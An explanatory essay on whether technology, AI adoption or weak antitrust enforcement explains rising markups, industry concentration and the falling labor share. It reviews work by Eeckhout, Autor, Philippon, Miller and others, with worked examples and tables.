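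AI's effect on competition may also change as it spreads. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), an incomplete draft issued by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models AI adoption as having a fixed cost, so large firms adopt it first. As AI gets cheaper, these firms use more of it and take sales from others. Later, smaller firms adopt it too and win some of those sales back. In the model, concentration, the extent to which a few firms account for an industry's sales, therefore rises until about 15% of firms use AI, then starts to fall.

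US adoption is about 18%, just past the turning point, so the authors expect concentration to fall from here. But their calibrated model puts current adoption at 15.2%, almost exactly at that point.

The paper also compares nearly 90 US industries, measuring AI use by the share of job advertisements that list AI skills. In industries where that share rose by one standard deviation more between 2010 and 2018, the top firm's share of sales grew by about 8 percentage points more. This association almost disappeared between 2019 and 2025. Markups, however, grew faster in industries with more AI hiring in both periods, by about 5% in the first and 4% in the second for the same difference.

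Eeckhout argues in the 2021 review that concentration is an unreliable measure of market power, so falling concentration would not refute him. In the model of Firooz and colleagues, the effect on markups depends on why AI spreads. If AI itself gets cheaper, the firms that use it have lower marginal costs, and the average markup keeps rising. If the fixed cost of adopting it falls, smaller firms with low markups eventually gain sales, and the average declines. Firooz and colleagues take the persistent link between AI and markups as evidence that AI has so far spread mainly because it got cheaper.

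That link is only a correlation, and they estimate markups from cost of goods sold, which has the problems already described. Better forecasting could also raise these markups without any increase in market power, as Eeckhout and Veldkamp describe.

Among developers, the evidence is closer to what Eeckhout expected, but still mixed. *Competition in the age of AI* links AI patenting to faster markup growth, particularly in information and communication technology, where firms sell AI as a product. But the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a brief from June 2026, describes strong rivalry among developers of language models. Their number rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%.

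The fall in prices is weak evidence of competition. Eeckhout made this point in the 2021 review about memory chips, whose prices would have fallen massively anyway because of technical progress. Turnover among leading developers is better evidence. The OECD counts a developer as at the frontier if it offers the cheapest model of a given quality. The number of such developers rose from two to eight in three years, and each typically stayed there for only a few months. In Eeckhout's terms, there is still plenty of competition for the market. There may be less competition in the market than the figure of eight suggests, because a cheap, simple model and an expensive, powerful one can both be at the frontier without being close substitutes.

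Eeckhout's argument about fixed costs applies more clearly to the chips and data centers that developers depend on. Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main chips for AI, in 2023, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. The five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. Few newcomers could match that spending, although open-source models let smaller developers start without training their own. Many new AI companies attract venture capital, but according to *Competition in the age of AI*, large incumbents frequently buy them, as Facebook bought Instagram.

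## Whether technology or mergers made superstar firms dominant

Some firms became dominant through mergers rather than technology. The Belgian brewer AB InBev sells about a third of the world's beer, and Eeckhout attributes its dominance to its mergers, above all with Anheuser-Busch in 2008 and SABMiller in 2016. He thinks the authorities should have blocked these deals, and cites a study by Alviarez, Head and Mayer that found no sign of cost savings, while prices rose. By contrast, Amazon and the clothing company Inditex grew mainly by investing in their own businesses.

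In *The Profit Paradox*, Eeckhout contrasts AB InBev with Apple in the same way and proposes different remedies. Stricter merger control could have stopped AB InBev but would have done little about Apple. For Apple, he would rather require interoperability, for example by making its phones work with other companies' chargers.

AB InBev's history suggests that a firm can become dominant without a large gain in efficiency, and Inditex and Apple show that it can do so without buying its main rivals. But a few chosen cases cannot show how common each route is, and Eeckhout calls his examples "cherry-picked". Most of the measured rise in US markups had happened by 2000, before AB InBev's two largest deals, so those deals cannot explain it. The US Justice Department allowed the second deal on the condition that AB InBev give up SABMiller's share of the Miller business in America.

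### Superstar firms and the labor share

Data on whole industries are a better guide. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, set out to explain why workers receive a smaller part of national income than they used to. In their model, a firm's labor share depends on its markup:

labor share = output elasticity of labor ÷ markup

Dorn (2021) illustrates this in *The rise of superstar firms* by comparing Walmart with a small family store. Walmart charges less, but markup makes up a larger share of its prices, so a smaller share goes to workers, even if Walmart pays them no less. When sales move from small stores to Walmart, the labor share of the whole industry falls.

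Tougher competition can start this process. Suppose the output elasticity of labor is 0.6. Small firms have a markup of 1.2 and a labor share of 50%, while a superstar has a markup of 2.0 and a labor share of 30%. If the superstar earns 20% of the industry's income, the industry's labor share is 46%. Then price comparison websites make customers less loyal, and markups fall to 1.1 and 1.8. Labor shares rise to 55% and 33%, but the superstar, whose prices are lowest, now earns 70% of the income. The industry's labor share drops to 40% and its average markup rises from 1.36 to 1.59, even though every firm has cut its markup.

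If the superstar had grown only to 40%, the labor share would have stayed at 46%. In the model, whether the labor share falls depends on how much more productive the best firms are than the rest. The two effects cancel exactly under the distribution of productivity that economists usually assume, and the labor share falls only if productivity is more unequal than that.

Autor and colleagues used data from 1982 to 2012 from the US Economic Census, which covers businesses of all sizes every five years. The data include 676 industries in six sectors that together make up about 80% of employment and GDP. Concentration rose in all six sectors. The four largest firms' share of sales in an average industry grew by about 14 percentage points in retail and 6 in manufacturing. Leading firms also became more specialized. The largest firm in an industry was active in an average of 13 other industries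 in 1982, but fewer than 9 in 2012, so Amazon's expansion into many markets is unusual.

The labor share fell most where concentration rose most. In manufacturing, when the top four firms' share of sales rose 10 points more in one industry than in another, payroll's share of value added (sales minus materials and other purchased inputs) fell about 1.5 points more. The relationship is negative in all six sectors and about twice as strong in high-tech industries. But at the manufacturing rate, the sector's 6-point rise in concentration would account for only about 1 point of its 16-point fall in the labor share.

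Superstars play a much larger role in a direct breakdown of that fall. Reallocation among surviving firms accounts for 13 of the 16 points and a lower labor share at the average firm for 3, while the effects of firms opening and closing cancel out. The census does not record value added outside manufacturing, so the next table uses payroll as a share of sales. The changes are in percentage points, and entry and exit account for the remainder.

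| Sector | Average surviving firm | Reallocation | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, 1982–2012 | −1.7 | −4.5 | −6.7 |
| Retail, 1982–2012 | +4.4 | −5.4 | −0.9 |
| Wholesale, 1982–2012 | +4.7 | −4.6 | −0.1 |
| Services, 1982–2012 | +1.7 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Utilities and transportation, 1992–2012 | +0.4 | −3.2 | −1.8 |
| Finance, 1992–2012 | +4.9 | −0.8 | +3.3 |

Reallocation lowered the payroll share in every sector, but in retail and wholesale it did little more than offset an increase at the average firm. The overall payroll share fell by a large amount only in manufacturing, although national accounts data show a clearer decline in other sectors.

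The method also exaggerates how much of the change comes from sales moving between firms, because it weights every firm equally when it averages their labor shares. Suppose an industry has 100 firms and one of them makes half the sales. If that firm's labor share drops from 40% to 30% and nothing else changes, the industry's labor share falls by 5 points. The average firm's falls by only 0.1 points, so the method counts the other 4.9 as reallocation, although no sales have moved. The reallocation column may therefore include the effect of superstars raising their own markups, as Eeckhout's argument predicts.

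Mergers could create a similar pattern, because the census assigns an acquired factory to its new owner. Autor and colleagues therefore repeated the breakdown for individual establishments, such as factories and shops, and found much the same result. A change of owner does not by itself move sales from one factory to another, so mergers probably do not explain most of the reallocation. They may still explain part of the rise in concentration.

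Autor and colleagues doubt that weak antitrust enforcement is the main cause of rising concentration. Concentration rose most in industries with fast growth in productivity and innovation, and Europe had similar trends although its authorities were tougher on large firms. They name tougher competition, network effects and the fixed cost of information technology as possible causes, but their data do not separate these.

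### Why Eeckhout prefers markups to concentration

Eeckhout accepts the superstar account and cites it often, and he, De Loecker and Unger also find that most reallocation happens within industries. But in the 2021 review he objects to using concentration to measure market power. A common measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in percent. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and 5,000 for two equal firms. To calculate it, economists have to decide where a market ends, and the market may be a metropolitan area for IKEA but a few blocks for a coffee shop.

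Concentration can also rise when competition gets tougher. Chinese imports drove many American makers of clothes and furniture out of business, which left fewer domestic firms. De Loecker and Eeckhout found that markups fell in the industries most exposed to these imports.

This objection is weaker against Autor and colleagues than against researchers who treat concentration as proof of market power, because competition can cause concentration in their own model. But it does mean that we can't use rising concentration to tell which of the two accounts is right. Markups at individual firms are better evidence. Each firm's markup should have fallen if tougher competition created the superstars, whereas leading firms' markups should have risen if they kept part of their cost savings, as in Eeckhout's account of incomplete pass-through. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger disagree with Benkard and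 colleagues about, among other things, whether markups within existing firms rose or fell, so resolving their dispute over the data would also help explain what created the superstars.

### Separating technology from the number of competitors

De Loecker, Eeckhout and Mongey (2021), in *Quantifying Market Power and Business Dynamism in the Macroeconomy*, try to separate the causes with a model of the US economy. It consists of many small markets, each with a limited number of firms that could enter. A firm enters if its profit would cover a fixed cost, and its markup then depends on its market share, *s*:

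markup = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* ÷ 1.20 − (1 − *s*) ÷ 5.75)

The elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily customers switch, is 1.20 between different kinds of product and 5.75 between firms in the same market. With these values, a tiny firm has a markup of 1.21, a firm with a quarter of the market 1.51, and a firm with half of it 2.01. A leader's markup rises whether it gains market share because its technology improves or because a rival disappears, so markups alone cannot identify the cause.

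For this reason, the authors add two other statistics. One is job turnover, the jobs that firms add or cut in a year as a share of all jobs, and the other is overhead as a share of total cost. Each possible cause affects the three statistics differently.

| Change in the model | Markups | Job turnover | Overhead share | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer potential competitors | up | down | down | down |
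| Larger productivity differences between firms | up | up | down | up |
| Higher fixed costs | up | up | up | up or down |

Between 1980 and 2016, markups and the overhead share rose while job turnover fell. No single change in the model can produce all three trends. Job turnover falls only if there are fewer potential competitors, because a dominant firm passes on less of any change in its costs in its prices, so its sales and workforce change less. The overhead share rises only if fixed costs rise. The model also needs larger productivity differences between firms to match the size of these changes.

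The loss of competitors alone would have raised markups by about half as much as they actually rose, and higher fixed costs alone by about twice as much. The effects are not additive, because higher fixed costs deter fewer entrants when there are fewer to begin with. The authors attribute roughly half of the rise to each.

The model infers the number of potential competitors from the three statistics, and that number could have fallen because of mergers, legal barriers to entry or technology itself, so the result does not show that mergers are responsible for half. The calculation also relies on a markup increase of about 33 points, which Benkard and colleagues dispute, and treats overhead as a fixed cost.

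In a 2023 review of *The Profit Paradox*, Paseyro Mayol and Peruzzi object that Eeckhout sometimes presents a possible explanation of the falling labor share as if it were the actual one. The same caution applies to this model. It reproduces some trends it was not fitted to, including the falling labor share and the decline in new firms, but other causes could also have produced them.

### The cost to welfare

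De Loecker, Eeckhout and Mongey estimate that welfare was 9% lower under the technology and competition of 2016 than under those of 1980. This means that a 9% cut in consumption would have made households in 1980 as badly off as the model's households in 2016. The model leaves out general growth. Output actually grew by 2.6% a year over the period, so Americans were not poorer in 2016.

The estimated 10% loss of output is the net result of two losses and a gain. Higher markups reduced output by about 8%, because firms that charge more sell less and hire fewer people. Overhead reduced it by another 7%, because it takes workers away from production. Output rose by about 5% as sales moved to more productive firms and some of the weakest dropped out. Customers therefore benefited from the superstars' efficiency, but they lost more from those firms' markups and overhead.

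Eeckhout's 2026 lecture puts the total cost of market power at about 8% of GDP. That figure compares the economy with one in which firms have no market power, while the 9% welfare loss compares 2016 with 1980, when firms already had some. Welfare also takes account of how much people work, which GDP does not. The lower figure therefore does not mean that the problem has shrunk since 2016. It is also not necessarily the same as the model's 8% loss from higher markups. A loss of 8% or 9% would be large, given that economists usually put the cost of inflation at around 1% of GDP.

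### Philippon's case against US antitrust policy

Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, mainly blames policy. In *The Great Reversal* (2019), he argues that profits and concentration have risen in the US since about 2000 but not in Europe. Both regions use the same technology, so if technology were the cause, both should show the same trend. Philippon concludes that American authorities allowed too many mergers and that companies lobbied for rules that protect them, while Europe enforced competition law more strictly.

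Eeckhout agrees that weak enforcement is one cause but considers technology at least as important. His main reply is that Philippon mostly compares the United States and Europe after 2000, because he has little European company data from before then. Eeckhout says that average markups were flat in both regions between 2000 and 2010, but that among listed companies they rose in both over the longer period since 1980.

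He also disputes Philippon's measures. By one of them, the eight largest firms' share of sales rose by 7% in the US between 2000 and 2010 and stayed level in Europe, but a study by Bajgar and colleagues found that concentration rose in Europe too. Philippon's comparison of consumer prices, including the price of a Big Mac, leaves out what the goods cost to produce. Eeckhout also points out that AB InBev and Inditex are both European.

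The reply weakens Philippon's argument but doesn't settle the matter. Eeckhout acknowledges that his long series covers only listed companies, which may not be typical. The location of a company's headquarters is also a poor guide to where it has market power. Average markups also obscure a difference between the US and Europe. They rose in the US mainly because high-markup firms grew, and in Europe mainly because the highest markups increased.

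Even identical trends in the United States and Europe would not prove that technology was responsible, because merger policy could have been too lenient in both places. Eeckhout's view of AB InBev implies that it sometimes was. Autor and colleagues' argument from Europe has the same weakness, unless European authorities were strict enough to prevent the mergers that mattered.

### Evidence from six industries

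Studies of single industries can identify causes that economy-wide averages hide. *Industrial Organization and the Rise of Market Power* (Miller 2024) reviews research on six industries, most of it covering several decades.

| Industry | Markups | Prices after inflation | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged consumer goods | up | about flat | lower costs, less price-sensitive shoppers |
| Cement | slightly up | about flat | larger and more efficient kilns |
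| Wholesaling | up | flat or slightly down | information technology, global sourcing |
| Steel | down | down | small mills that recycle scrap |
| Cars | down | up | better cars, more efficient production |
| Airlines | up | down, excluding fees | fuel prices, less intense competition |

Wholesaling fits Eeckhout's argument best. The largest wholesalers invested in information technology, warehouses and foreign suppliers, which lowered their costs by more than their prices. Cement and steel show that new technology can raise or lower markups. Modern cement kilns made large plants cheaper to run, and the number of US cement plants fell from 163 to 89 between 1974 and 2019. In steel, small mills made it possible to compete at a much smaller scale. Between 1963 and 2002, markups fell from 1.8 to 1.1 at the small mills and from 1.4 to 1.2 at the older mills.

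Miller concludes that technology was the main force behind these changes and that the studies do not point to weak antitrust enforcement. In cement, however, mergers and plant closures were among the main reasons for higher markups. Miller also cautions that the six industries have unusually good data and stable institutions, so they may not represent the wider economy. None of them is a digital platform industry like Facebook's.

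Miller offers two further arguments. In a 2023 study with three coauthors, he found almost no relationship between changes in firms' markups and changes in their industries' prices since 1980. He argues that if weak enforcement had raised markups, prices should have risen too. But a merger can raise markups without raising prices. Suppose the leader in the first example, whose price fell from $12 to $9, had bought the only rival with the same technology. The price would still have fallen, even though the merger caused the high markup.

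Miller also cites research by Macher and Mayo, who found that between 1979 and 2017 US authorities became more than twice as likely to challenge a proposed merger. This is evidence against a general collapse of enforcement, although challenges may also have become more likely because companies proposed more harmful mergers. Paseyro Mayol and Peruzzi instead cite research showing that the authorities' resources have declined since 1990 while mergers have increased.

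Miller thinks strict enforcement is still important even if technology is the main cause, and that in some industries it is more important than before. When new technology leaves room for only a few firms, they can collude more easily, and a merger between two of them does more harm.
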